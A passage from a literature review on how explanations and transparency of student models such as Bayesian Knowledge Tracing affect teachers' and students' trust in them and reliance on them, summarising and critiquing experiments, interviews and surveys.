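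The planned experiment always presents the AI's rationale with extra information about the task. If teachers do better, the reason could be that they were reminded of the marking scheme, not that they saw the AI's reasoning. A fourth group given the marking scheme but no rationale would separate these two explanations.

Another registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, will have one-third of its teachers grade a handwritten script alone, one-third with an ordinary chatbot, and one-third with an assistant set up to be either consistently fair or consistently harsh. This should show whether teachers notice a biased assistant when they can ask it questions, since the Greek teachers could not ask questions about their suggested grade.

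## Experiments with students and general users

Experiments with college students and paid online volunteers examined questions that the teacher experiments did not, such as whether people need to recognise the information behind a prediction and how they react when someone explains BKT to them. Most of these participants judged strangers or imagined themselves as learners, so the results may not apply directly to teachers.

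### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A list of a model's most important inputs helps only readers who know what the inputs mean. In *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance*, Tang and Bosch (2025) tested how much this matters with 179 American college students. Participants received five facts about each of several other students, along with a model's prediction, to help them predict whether that student had passed or failed. All the models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the researchers selected versions that were right 70% to 75% of the time. The models differed in where the five facts, or features, came from.

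Human experts had designed some of the features, such as how many of a student's test scores were above the class average. A program called Featuretools had generated others by combining database records, such as the highest running count of assignments submitted. TSFRESH, a program that searches for statistical patterns over time, had produced the strangest ones, such as the correlation of a line drawn through the average number of mouse clicks in a student's last five actions. Participants read plain-English descriptions of all the features.

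For each case, participants first made their own prediction. They then saw the model's prediction and decided three more times, first with basic information about the model, then with the importance of each feature, and finally with a SHAP chart.

| Average per participant | Expert-made | Featuretools | TSFRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 8.71 | 7.89 | 6.77 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 2.41 | 2.34 | 1.81 |
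| Right advice rejected | 0.88 | 1.76 | 3.42 |
| Initial trust (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.11 | 2.70 |
| Seconds per decision | 32 | 23 | 25 |

Familiar features raised trust and the number of correct decisions, but participants also accepted more wrong advice. Tang and Bosch had predicted the opposite for wrong advice, because they expected people to defer to complicated machine-made features. Haste does not explain the errors, since participants took longest over the expert-made features. The researchers suggest that familiar features make people overconfident that they understand the model, so they check it less. (The paper's chart of initial trust gives 3.11 to TSFRESH and 2.70 to Featuretools, but its regression implies the reverse, and the table follows the regression.)

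The paper reports 9 rounds with wrong advice and 28 with right advice, but a total of 36 rounds instead of 37. The averages for each type of feature add up to 12, so participants probably had 12 rounds with each type, made up of four cases with three decisions per case. If the advice was wrong in 3 of the 12 rounds, participants accepted 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice with expert-made features, 80% and 78% with Featuretools, and 62% and 60% with TSFRESH.

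On this reading, familiar features may have helped people a little to tell good advice from bad, but mostly made them accept more of both. A participant who accepted all the advice would have made 9 correct decisions out of 12, more than the average with any type of feature. The wrong advice for each type may also have come from a single case shown three times. If so, the difference between 2.41 and 1.81 could depend on how plausible those cases looked.

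Every participant saw the SHAP charts last, so the experiment cannot isolate the charts' effect. It does show that people's trust in a model can depend on its inputs even when the kind of explanation is the same. BKT and PFA have an advantage here because their inputs are right and wrong answers, which people can understand without explanation.

### Explaining BKT to learners

Some developers have avoided BKT because they doubted that users would accept it. ASSISTments and Khan Academy chose a simpler rule, which counts a topic as learned after a set number of correct answers in a row. Williamson and Kizilcec, in *Effects of Algorithmic Transparency in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing on Trust* (2021), had heard informally that developers worried users such as mathematics teachers might not understand BKT and might lose confidence in the whole platform. They tested this idea in a preregistered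 experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand.

The researchers asked 170 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to imagine preparing for a university entrance exam with an app that moves on once it decides they have learned a topic. Everyone first read about a rule that required three right answers in a row, and then read one sentence about BKT. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also read a list of the information BKT uses. Separately, half saw a sample student's results as a plain table of right and wrong answers, and half saw the table coloured to show the probability of mastery. The analysis covers the 136 people who answered the comprehension questions correctly and did not already know BKT.

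Participants preferred BKT even without an explanation. In all four groups, the average preference was between "slightly" and "moderately" in favour of BKT, and the explanations did not change it significantly (p = 0.53). The three-in-a-row rule is as transparent as a student model can be, since anyone can apply it by looking at the last three answers, but these participants rated the more complicated BKT as more accurate and more trustworthy. One wrote that BKT better matched the complexity of their learning.

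Explanations did raise BKT's ratings relative to the simple rule's for perceived accuracy (p = 0.02), confidence that the app would prepare the user well (p = 0.04) and perceived sophistication (p < 0.001). The paper also reports a gain in trust, but that result misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08). Participants' ratings of how well they understood BKT did not change significantly.

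The explanation was also inaccurate for standard BKT. Participants were told that the algorithm considers the difficulty of each question, the number of hints requested and the time taken to answer, but the standard model uses none of these. One participant who had seen only the short description rejected the simple rule because a student might get three very easy questions in a row. Standard BKT has much the same weakness, because it uses one guess probability for every question on a skill. Some of BKT's popularity in this experiment may therefore come from strengths it does not have.

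A pilot study also suggests that understanding a model and wanting to use it are separate. *What's more important when developing math recommender systems* (Dai, Flanagan and Ogata, 2026) compared three ways of recommending mathematics quizzes. The transparent version estimates a student's mastery of named concepts from past quizzes, then predicts success from the concepts a new quiz requires. The opaque version learns unnamed factors that explain past answers, and the third version combines the two. How understandable people found the explanations did not indicate how useful they thought them for learning mathematics or whether they intended to use the system. With only 12 participants, the study gives a reason to measure these attitudes separately but does not establish how they are related.

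### Disclosing some of BKT's limitations

Williamson and Kizilcec explained how BKT works but not where it fails. Yeh, Cowit and Howley, in *Designing for Student Understanding of Learning Analytics Algorithms* (2023), varied how much students learned about its limitations. They first asked seven undergraduates who knew BKT well to think aloud while solving problems about it, and used the results to build an interactive lesson. The lesson teaches BKT's parameters through exercises in American Sign Language and then covers four limitations, including that BKT does not allow for forgetting and ignores how quickly a student answers.

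American undergraduates took one of three versions of the lesson. The long version taught BKT's limitations through interactive activities, the short version replaced the activities with a text summary and pictures, and the third left the limitations out. On a test about the limitations, students averaged 94% with the long version, 92% with the short one and 88% with the third, which was significantly lower than the other two.

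Students who took the short version trusted BKT significantly less than either of the other groups, so trust did not follow the same order. Learning about the algorithm's faults does not seem enough to explain this, since students who took the long version knew at least as much about them. Yeh and colleagues conclude that giving some information about an algorithm's limitations is not always better than giving none.

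That conclusion is correct if the aim is a favourable opinion of BKT, but if students should instead trust BKT in proportion to its quality, lower trust after learning about real faults could be an improvement. The experiment did not measure whether students relied on BKT more appropriately. Students did judge how fair it would be for BKT or a person to make various decisions, but their answers did not differ significantly between the groups.

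The short version differed from the long one in format as well as in detail. Students also rated its design and effectiveness lower, so they may have disliked the algorithm it described because they found the lesson dull. The researchers recruited 197 students but analysed only 64, mainly because many did not complete the tests satisfactorily. If students gave up at different rates in the three groups, the groups that remained may not have been comparable. Each group had about 20 people, so the result needs to be replicated before a developer uses it to decide how much to disclose.

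### Explanations that a language model writes

Charts such as SHAP plots are hard for most people to read, and developers increasingly ask language models to explain them in words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested the effect of these explanations on 128 people recruited online. Each participant saw charts from seven applications outside education, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards, once with only the chart and once with an added explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol.

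After each chart, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction. With the written explanations, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were highly significant, and both averages rose in all seven applications. Ratings rose most among people who rarely used such charts. An earlier round with 63 other people and explanations by GPT-4o produced slightly larger gains, so the effect does not seem to depend on using the newest model.

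Truss and colleagues did not test comprehension, and they note that participants may only have felt that they understood more. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with an explanation, which was not a significant difference. The published example of an explanation is about 200 words long, so many participants must have skimmed it or spent less time on the chart.

Nearly all of the increase in trust was statistically associated with the increase in perceived understanding. However, the researchers measured understanding but did not vary it separately, so they could not establish that it caused the increase in trust. A person who likes a clear text might rate both their trust and their understanding higher.

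The explanations also went beyond describing the charts, because the researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end with the benefits for real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards included a report that heatmaps like the one on the screen had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust a system, but it describes performance and doesn't explain how the model reached its prediction. Printing that one sentence under the chart might have increased trust by the same amount.

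Other experiments have tested whether written explanations change decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice by type of data. But their effect on how often people accepted the AI's advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. The teacher experiments showed much the same pattern.

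Making explanations more persuasive does not seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the AI's prediction made more accurate decisions than the AI did. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations that a language model had written to persuade. To outperform the AI, people have to overrule it at the right moments, which is harder when every prediction comes with a persuasive argument.

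### Explanations and decisions in general

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed answers. People who received AI predictions with explanations did better than people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received only the predictions by just 0.09 standard deviations. Most of the benefit therefore came from the predictions.

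An effect of 0.09 standard deviations is small in practice. Chen and colleagues tested some tutors with the AI's verdict alone, and those tutors' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. On that scale, explanations would lead to about one more correct decision in every 85.

Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.05 and not significant in the studies that Haag considered least prone to bias, and 0.28 in those most prone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Lists of influential inputs had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations of opaque models, so the review provides little evidence about models whose parameters people can read directly. The results also varied between studies, so explanations could help in some tasks and do harm in others even though the average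 effect is near zero.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The influence could run in either direction, since people who already trust a system may judge its explanations more kindly. Hoff and Bashir's model of trust would predict a weak correlation.

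### What carries over to teachers

Unlike these participants, teachers know their students, are responsible for them and will meet them again. Professional knowledge alone does not stop explanations from affecting people, as Chen and colleagues found with tutors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed earlier experiments, also found that expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. Their accuracy did rise by 3 percentage points when the researchers combined their judgements with the AI's independent ones.

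#### Knowing the students

Tang and Bosch's participants had only five facts about a stranger. A teacher who has watched a learner for months has other evidence, which should weaken the tendency to accept wrong advice when it is based on familiar features. But if the model's predictions and the teacher's judgments are both based on missed homework, they will be wrong in the same cases, and the teacher will take the agreement as confirmation.

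Teachers would probably be even more likely than these participants to reject correct advice based on obscure features. They can check a test average against their own records, but not a correlation of mouse clicks, so they have little reason to accept such a prediction when it conflicts with what they know about a learner.

Explanations should have less effect on how accurate BKT seems to teachers who know their class. Williamson and Kizilcec's participants could judge the algorithm only by its description and a sample table, but a teacher can see whether the learners BKT rates as ready really are. Language-model text might increase perceived understanding at least as much among teachers, because few of them use SHAP charts and inexperienced people gained most. The gain in trust is less likely to last if the text contradicts what a teacher has seen.

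#### Being responsible for them

These participants had little to lose from a wrong decision. Tang and Bosch offered a $2 bonus to the most accurate tenth, and Truss and colleagues asked only for ratings. Teachers who have to justify a decision to a parent should check advice more carefully and so over-rely on it less, but they can also use an explanation as a justification. A teacher who can say that a learner's test scores were below the class average may accept a doubtful prediction more readily than one who can cite only a number from a computer. Having to justify decisions could therefore strengthen the preference for familiar features even if it makes teachers check more carefully.

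The effect of responsibility on Yeh and colleagues' result is just as uncertain. Teachers who have to answer for a model's mistakes have more reason than students to learn its limitations, and might value even a short summary. But they also have less time, so if a school offers both versions, most will probably read the short one, which produced the lowest trust.

Williamson and Kizilcec's participants imagined an exam that mattered to them, so they may have seen BKT, the more elaborate algorithm, as more careful treatment. A teacher who has to explain to thirty learners why only some may move on has a practical reason to prefer the simpler rule of three right answers in a row. Teachers are therefore likely to prefer BKT less strongly, and could prefer the simpler rule.

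#### Meeting them again

In Tang and Bosch's experiment, trust changed by about the same amount with every type of feature, so the expert-made features kept their initial advantage. They infer that first impressions are fairly stable. But their participants met a series of strangers in one session, whereas a teacher who moves a learner on because of a mastery estimate can see in the next lesson whether the learner copes. Such experience should also weaken the effects that language-model text and a short list of limitations have on trust.

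Repeated use could strengthen the small effect that Haag found on decisions. Over several weeks, people may learn from explanations which kinds of advice tend to be wrong, even when an explanation does not help with the decision at hand. Haag excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after a task, as help with later tasks, so the review does not cover this kind of learning.

Teachers can learn from experience only if they find out when the model was wrong, which is easier with mastery estimates than with predictions of failure. Teachers may not know a course's result for months, and by then they may have influenced it. If a student predicted to fail passes after extra help, the teacher cannot tell whether the prediction was wrong or the help worked.

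## Interviews and rating studies with teachers

Experiments measure how often teachers follow a model but rarely record why. In interviews and rating studies, teachers say which explanations they trust and what they want from a student model besides accuracy. Their answers are hard to interpret because teachers usually cannot check whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They can only judge whether it sounds right, which is more likely if it matches what they already believe.

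### Explanations in the language of the subject

Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance*, tested whether teachers trust an AI system more when they understand its explanations. They showed 41 practising chemistry teachers AI recommendations with several kinds of explanation, and measured how well the teachers understood the explanations, how much they trusted the system and whether they accepted its advice. They built on Hoff and Bashir's model of trust and treated understanding as the link between an explanation and trust. Understanding, trust and acceptance were significantly and positively correlated. Teachers found explanations in terms of chemistry easier to understand than those in terms of data.

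A likely reason is that teachers can check and use an explanation written in terms they already know. A chemistry teacher who reads that some students confuse moles with grams can look for the same mistake in their lab reports, and already knows exercises that would help. A teacher who sees a chart showing that one input lowered a score by 0.2 has nothing to look for. Tang and Bosch found that college students also preferred familiar inputs, and accepted more wrong advice when the inputs were familiar. The chemistry study measured whether teachers accepted recommendations, but not whether the ones they accepted were right, so it does not rule out the same problem among teachers.

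The correlations could also have come about in two ways. Some teachers may rate everything highly, including their own understanding. In that case, better explanations would not change anyone's trust. Or the same teacher may trust a recommendation more when its explanation is clearer, as designers hope. Even then, agreeing with a recommendation may make its explanation seem clearer.

Feldman-Maggor, Nazaretsky and Alexandron (2024), in *Explainable AI for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, describe a way to automatically generate something close to an explanation in subject terms. They worked with a program that groups students with similar knowledge by comparing their patterns of right and wrong answers. The program does not name what the members of a group have in common, so the researchers trained a second model, a random forest, to predict each student's group from the same answers. They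 then used SHAP to find which test questions mattered most for the prediction. A teacher sees a short list of these questions. Most teachers already know the questions or can work out the skill involved by reading them.

In a chemistry exercise with 13 questions, the program sorted students into four groups. Questions 9, 6, 8 and 5 were the most important for both Group 1 and Group 3, although Group 1 mostly answered them correctly and Group 3 mostly got questions 9, 8 and 5 wrong. To see which group needs help, a teacher therefore needs a second display, a table that colours a question green if more than 70% of the group answered it correctly and red if fewer than half did. The explanation also describes the random forest rather than the original sorting, though the two agreed for about 92% of students. In interviews, teachers interpreted these displays differently from one another.

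### Real and falsified explanations

If teachers judge explanations by how plausible they sound, they should sometimes prefer a false one. *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested this by interviewing 21 university teachers of science, engineering and computing about neural networks that predict from students' clicks whether the students will pass a course. Ten of the teachers considered a programming course offered both as an open online course and as a "flipped" course, in which students watch videos before class. The other eleven considered two open online courses, one in numerical analysis and one in geomatics, the science of mapping.

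Before seeing any explanation, the educators chose two kinds of student behaviour that they thought best indicated success and two that best indicated failure. The options included how many videos a student watched to the end and how many different quiz problems they tried. The educators then saw three unlabelled charts, one made with LIME, one with SHAP and one deliberately falsified. The researchers made the false chart by taking a counterfactual explanation and switching some behaviours from signs of passing to signs of failing. The educators believed that all three charts came from state-of-the-art methods.

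| Course | SHAP | LIME | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped (10 educators) | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Programming, online (10 educators) | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Numerical analysis (11 educators) | 54.5% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Geomatics (11 educators) | 0% | 81.8% | 18.2% |

(The paper gives 19.2% for the last figure, but two educators out of eleven make 18.2%.)

The educators chose the falsified chart in 12 of 42 cases (29%), compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among three charts. Their choices were not random, however, since in two of the courses at least eight in ten educators chose the same chart, which would rarely happen by chance. They evidently shared some idea of what a good explanation for those courses looked like, but they preferred SHAP in one course and LIME in the other.

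Only three of the 21 educators chose the same method for both of their courses. The labels were shuffled between courses, so educators could not deliberately stick with a method. Given how popular each chart was in each course, about four repeats would be expected even if each educator's two choices were unrelated. Swamy and colleagues take the result as a sign that educators were inconsistent, but the result shows that they judged each chart by its content and that the same method can produce a convincing chart for one course but not for another.

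It is also unclear whether educators who avoided the falsified chart chose well. LIME and SHAP picked out very different features of the same networks, and sometimes differed on whether a behaviour was a good or a bad sign. In the numerical analysis and geomatics courses, SHAP treated trying many different problems as a sign of failure, while LIME treated it as neutral or as a sign of success. Nobody knew which was closer to what the network actually did, and educators could not tell from a bar chart. They would have needed to change a student's record and see what happened to the prediction.

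#### Did the educators choose what they already believed?

Swamy and colleagues conclude that educators trusted explanations that matched their beliefs. The results for the geomatics course fit this conclusion well. Seven of the eleven educators had said beforehand that trying many different problems was a sign of success. Nine then chose LIME, and none chose SHAP, whose explanation linked the same behaviour to failure. But SHAP's explanation also linked this behaviour to failure in the numerical analysis course, where six educators chose SHAP and none chose LIME, so this one belief cannot explain both results.

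The overall figures are less convincing. The behaviours that educators had picked in advance matched the chart they chose in only 26% of cases. The paper does not report how often those behaviours matched the charts they rejected, so the 26% figure does not show how much prior belief explains their choices. It would explain a good deal if the rejected charts matched in 10% of cases, but nothing if they also matched in 26%.

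The interview question favoured agreement. Interviewers asked educators which explanation they agreed with most and why, and the paper reports the answers as trust. A person can agree that watching videos matters without trusting a network to judge who will fail. Someone who wants to learn from a model might even value an explanation they disagree with, if they have reason to think it is faithful.

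#### Ideas for improving courses

Despite their doubts, 18 of the 21 educators (86%) suggested at least one way to improve a course. The researchers had shown them which behaviours differed most in importance between the two courses, and in which weeks those behaviours mattered. In one course, the time students took to get a quiz question right mattered most near the end. Several educators concluded that the late quizzes became difficult too abruptly and suggested easier warm-up questions. Others wanted shorter videos or a different order of topics.

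This shows that explanations can get educators thinking, which may be useful even if the explanations are imperfect. But nobody tried out the educators' ideas to see if they were good. A comparison group would also have helped, because experienced teachers might have suggested shorter videos without seeing any charts. The educators also struggled with the fact that a behaviour can help predict an outcome without causing it. If students who pass spend longer on videos, making everyone watch more may still not help anyone pass.

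### Ratings of models that show which inputs they use

LIME and SHAP explain a network after it has been trained, so their explanations can be wrong. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) introduces networks that avoid part of this problem by limiting what the prediction can depend on. In the feature gating version, one network selects a few facts about the student and a second makes a prediction from those facts alone. On data from online courses, this version used about 10% of the 45 available facts for a typical student. A second version, group routing, works with categories of behaviour, such as effort or regularity, and gives each category its own network.

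The researchers asked 56 teachers, recruited through Prolific, to compare explanations from both versions with those from two older designs, a neural additive model (NAM) and a self-explaining neural network (SENN). A NAM uses a separate small network for each input and adds up the results. A SENN learns its own concepts during training and describes a student by the concepts most similar to that student. The teachers saw predictions for four students, each with a graph and a short text, and rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

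| Average rating | NAM | SENN | Group routing | Feature gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for understanding the prediction | 3.25 | 3.30 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Helps judge whether to trust the model | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Helps in giving the student feedback | 3.08 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Detailed enough | 3.18 | 3.76 | 3.10 | 3.67 |
| Every detail is necessary | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |

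Feature gating did significantly better than both older designs on every rating except completeness. Its advantage over NAM on a weighted average of the five ratings was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Detail and brevity were hard to combine. Teachers rated SENN best for detail and worst for brevity, and group routing best for brevity and worst for detail. Feature gating came close to the best on both, probably because a handful of named facts is short but still looks like a complete reason.

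The paper classes all four designs as interpretable, so the study cannot show whether teachers prefer transparent models to opaque ones. The designs are also not transparent in the way that BKT is. A teacher can see which facts feature gating used and be sure that it used no others, but cannot see why it selected those facts or how it combined them.

For the row on trust, teachers rated whether the explanation let them *judge* if they should trust the model. This is arguably a better goal than trust itself, since an explanation that helps teachers recognize a bad model would also deserve a high rating. But a teacher's feeling of being able to judge is no more reliable than other feelings of understanding, and the study did not test whether teachers could spot a wrong prediction.

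Presentation may explain some of the differences. Swamy and colleagues had to heavily rework the output of NAM and SENN so that teachers could read it, and they acknowledge that their choices influenced the ratings. A different designer might have drawn a better graph for NAM.

### When two models give different reasons

Networks trained on the same data can be equally accurate even when the explanations for their predictions differ. In Swamy's (2025) doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, five networks for the same online course differed only in the random numbers used to start training. All were about 98% accurate, but counterfactual explanations gave the time students spent on videos in week 10 an importance of 0 in one network and 0.34 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. A school that retrained its model could therefore get different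 explanations with no change in accuracy.

To find out how much this would bother people, Swamy ran five pilot interviews and then interviewed 15 learning scientists, all with teaching experience. They imagined teaching a course of more than 100 students and receiving reports on three of them from two teaching assistants. Both assistants thought the first student was struggling but gave slightly different reasons. For the second, their reasons had nothing in common, and for the third, they disagreed about whether the student was struggling. The interviewees then considered similar reports from two models. They learned that the models had the same design, had the same information as the assistants and were both 96.65% accurate.

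The specialists trusted about the same number of assistants in all three cases. Trust in the models fell as the disagreement grew, and dropped considerably once the reasons had nothing in common. All 15 believed that two assistants could agree about a student for different reasons, but three could not imagine this happening with two models of the same design. One participant said that people deserve a wider margin of error, while a well-trained model should be coherent.

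This double standard is partly reasonable. Two assistants may notice different things about a student, so their different reasons can both be true. If two models with the same design and data give unrelated reasons, the reasons probably depend on chance differences in training, and a teacher should be wary of acting on either. But six of the 15 specialists also said that models lacked a complete picture of the student, although Swamy had told them on screen that the models and the assistants had the same information. They were applying their general beliefs about computers, which the description did not change.

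The assistants also came first in the interviews. The specialists had already seen three disagreements by the time they reached the models, and may have become more critical. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were 15 people and no published test of the difference, but the pattern fits what the specialists said.

Some specialists in these interviews said that they trusted neither model but still based their help for the student on a reason one of the models gave. The specialists also tended to prefer whichever source gave reasons they could act on. For the second student, one assistant gave vague reasons and the other gave reasons that suggested what to do. Of the 15 specialists, 11 included the latter assistant among the sources they trusted. A reason such as "submits homework late" is easier to act on than one about general attitude, but this does not make it more likely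 to be the cause of the student's trouble.

### When a model contradicts the teacher

Teachers have stronger beliefs about their own students than about students presented to them in an interview. In *Confirmation bias and trust*, Nazaretsky and colleagues collected the opinions of science teachers who had used several kinds of AI-based software for schools. The teachers were reluctant to accept recommendations that contradicted what they already knew about their students. Most of the teachers interviewed for XIA took a similar view.

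Confirmation bias means giving too much weight to evidence that supports one's beliefs. Doubting a model that contradicts one's own knowledge is not necessarily biased. In an invented example, a teacher judges correctly in 80% of cases whether a learner has mastered a skill, a model is right in 73%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two agree in about 64% of cases. The teacher is right in 92% of the cases where they agree and 60% of the cases where they disagree. This teacher has good reason to trust advice that confirms a belief and to reject advice that contradicts it.

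A teacher who is right in only 65% of cases would do better to defer to the model when they disagree, because the model is right in 59% of those disagreements. Interviews cannot distinguish this teacher from one who is right to overrule the model, because both will say that the model was wrong about a student they know well. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether the teacher or the model was right.

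The example also shows why a high trust rating may mean little for decisions. Suppose both teachers always keep to their own judgement. They will remember many times when the model's output matched it, and might truthfully say that they trust the model. But the model will never have changed their decisions, so they will be right as often as they would be without it. A student model can improve a teacher's decisions only where its output differs from the teacher's judgement, which is where teachers say they trust it least.

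A transparent model could help most in these cases. A teacher who sees that a low BKT estimate rests on two wrong answers from last Friday, when the learner was ill, has good reason to dismiss the estimate. If it rests on ten wrong answers over three weeks, the teacher may have missed something. But the teacher has to look at the evidence before rejecting the estimate, and people tend to look harder for faults in conclusions they dislike.

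Nazaretsky and colleagues also found that teachers expected AI to be absolutely correct, even in tasks such as grading open-ended answers, where there may be no single correct result. Student models cannot meet this standard. If a BKT estimate of 0.79 is accurate, 21 out of every 100 learners with that estimate have not mastered the skill. A teacher who expects certainty will count all 21 as errors, even though the estimate was accurate for the group.

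Explanations will not help much if teachers object to algorithms in general. *To Advance AI Use in Education, Focus on Understanding Educators* raises the question of whether educators resist these systems because they lack explanations or because of algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm does better. The specialists in Swamy's interviews showed some signs of aversion, since they forgave assistants for disagreements that they held against models. However, teachers who express aversion do not always resist algorithms at work. The Greek teachers in the grading experiment doubted AI grading but still deferred to an AI's harsh grades.

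### Surveys of trust

Surveys reach many more teachers than interviews do, but they usually cover AI in general. For *What Explains Teachers' Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2025) surveyed schoolteachers in Brazil, Israel, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Teachers who understood AI better and felt more capable of using AI-based educational software saw more benefits in it, had fewer concerns and trusted it more. Trust differed between cultures but not between demographic groups.

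The result is often relevant to training but less relevant to transparency, because understanding AI in general is different from being able to see how a particular model reached an estimate. A teacher may know a lot about neural networks and still not know why DKT gave a learner 41%. The survey also does not establish that understanding produces trust, since teachers who already like the software have more reason to learn about it.

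Viberg and colleagues define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability by bringing the technology into everyday teaching. This is closer to a decision, whereas TOAST's performance scale measures the belief that a system performs well. A teacher might believe that a program is accurate but still refuse to depend on it because a mistake would embarrass a student or annoy a parent. Two studies that report "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

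A single score can also hide mixed feelings. An instructor can consider a chatbot competent and still worry about what it will do to students' work, and an average of the two attitudes would look like indifference. *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (2025) measured trust and distrust among American university instructors with six statements each. The answers formed two separate scales, and some instructors scored high on both. The separate scales are better evidence of mixed feelings than the high scores on both, because the researchers divided instructors at the median of each scale, and some would score high on both unless trust and distrust were exact opposites.

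*Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026) also found mixed opinions, with teachers seeing both benefits and risks in AI. The balance varied so much between countries that the paper warns against generalizing from a single country. The same caution applies to most of the studies of explanations, because each involved a small number of volunteers in one or a few countries.

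In some questionnaires, teachers predict their own reactions. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of a lesson-planning tool for schools with few resources, asks them to rate the statement that their trust in an AI tool will grow as they learn how it reaches its decisions. Teachers who agree believe the usual argument for transparency, but their agreement does not show that their own trust would grow. In the experiment by Yeh and colleagues, a short account of BKT's limitations lowered students' trust in it. The statement also does not allow for a sensible teacher who would trust a good model more after understanding it and a bad model less.

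### What teachers want to control

Teachers raise other concerns besides accuracy when they talk at length. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 schoolteachers and 16 students in Germany, separately, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Each participant saw eight short picture stories about AI in a classroom. In some, the software chose tasks, formed groups or offered help by itself, and in others the students decided. Each story had a good and a bad ending, and participants first said what they thought would happen next.

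Teachers insisted on being able to overrule the software's choice of task. One third-grade teacher explained that a task can turn out to be harder for a child than expected, and that the teacher then has to take a step back before the child becomes frustrated. Teachers also doubted that software could detect which students got along or who would try to sabotage a group.

These reasons complicate how experiments count errors. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a learner is ready for harder fractions, but the teacher assigns easier ones because the learner has had a bad morning. An experiment that compares the teacher's choice with the learner's true mastery would record this as under-reliance, even though the teacher may have agreed with the estimate and made a good decision based on something the model had no data on. Khalid and colleagues removed such reasons by using simulated students,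 which made their results easier to score but also excluded part of what teachers contribute.

Teachers also worried about how a model would affect their relationships with students. If software alerts a teacher that a student is struggling, walking straight to that student's desk makes the difficulty public. One teacher would talk to everyone in the room from time to time so that no student felt under suspicion. Another thought a student might feel less pressure without knowing that the software notified the teacher. That teacher would then want to see the model's findings without the student knowing about them. Students, however, wanted to know who could see their data and why.

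Many teachers feared that students would trust the software more than them, because a computer seems to have no hidden motive when it separates two friends. But the students mostly said that they trusted their teachers more. The researchers note that teachers who wrongly expect to be ignored might offer less help than students want. However, the teachers and students did not know each other, so the comparison is only between teachers and students in general. One student also said that they disliked their teacher and so hardly talked to them.

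Most teachers and students in Germany had never used such software in class, so the researchers used picture stories. The interviews therefore record expectations, some of which the stories may have shaped. In one of the bad endings, the teacher cannot change the groups that the software has formed, and anyone who has just seen that picture is likely to ask for a way to overrule the software. Still, university teachers in China raised a similar point without these pictures. In the interview study *Teachers' attitudes and behavioural intentions towards AI integration in Chinese higher education*, they judged AI by whether it suited their teaching aims and subject and left them in control.

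Control and explanation can partly replace each other. A teacher who can change an assigned task with one click has less need to know why the software chose it. *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (2024) drew on four rounds of interviews and tests with teenagers, teachers and software professionals. It found that explanations of why a program recommended an exercise did not always meet people's needs. The researchers built a control that lets learners adjust the difficulty of a series of exercises and see the effect before they start. The control resembles an editable learner model and lets people learn how the program behaves by trying it.

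The chemistry teachers interviewed by Feldman-Maggor and colleagues considered whether they understood a recommendation, whether it fitted their views on teaching, and whether the software would save them work. A clear explanation does not help with the last two if the recommended activity takes an hour to prepare or relies on a teaching method the teacher rejects. Explanations can also add to the workload, because the teacher has to read one for every student.

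## Evidence from systems used in schools and universities

Field studies can show whether staff act on a student model in their daily work and whether students benefit. They provide little direct evidence on transparency, because apparently none has compared similar groups of staff using transparent and opaque versions of the same system. Most of the larger studies also use data from before 2022.

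### Live information during a lesson

*Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes Lumilo, smart glasses that teachers wear while their classes work with a tutoring program. The teacher sees icons floating above students' heads. A red question mark, for example, means that the student will probably not master certain skills without more help than the program can give. The teacher can then open a screen that lists those skills, with examples of the student's recent errors.

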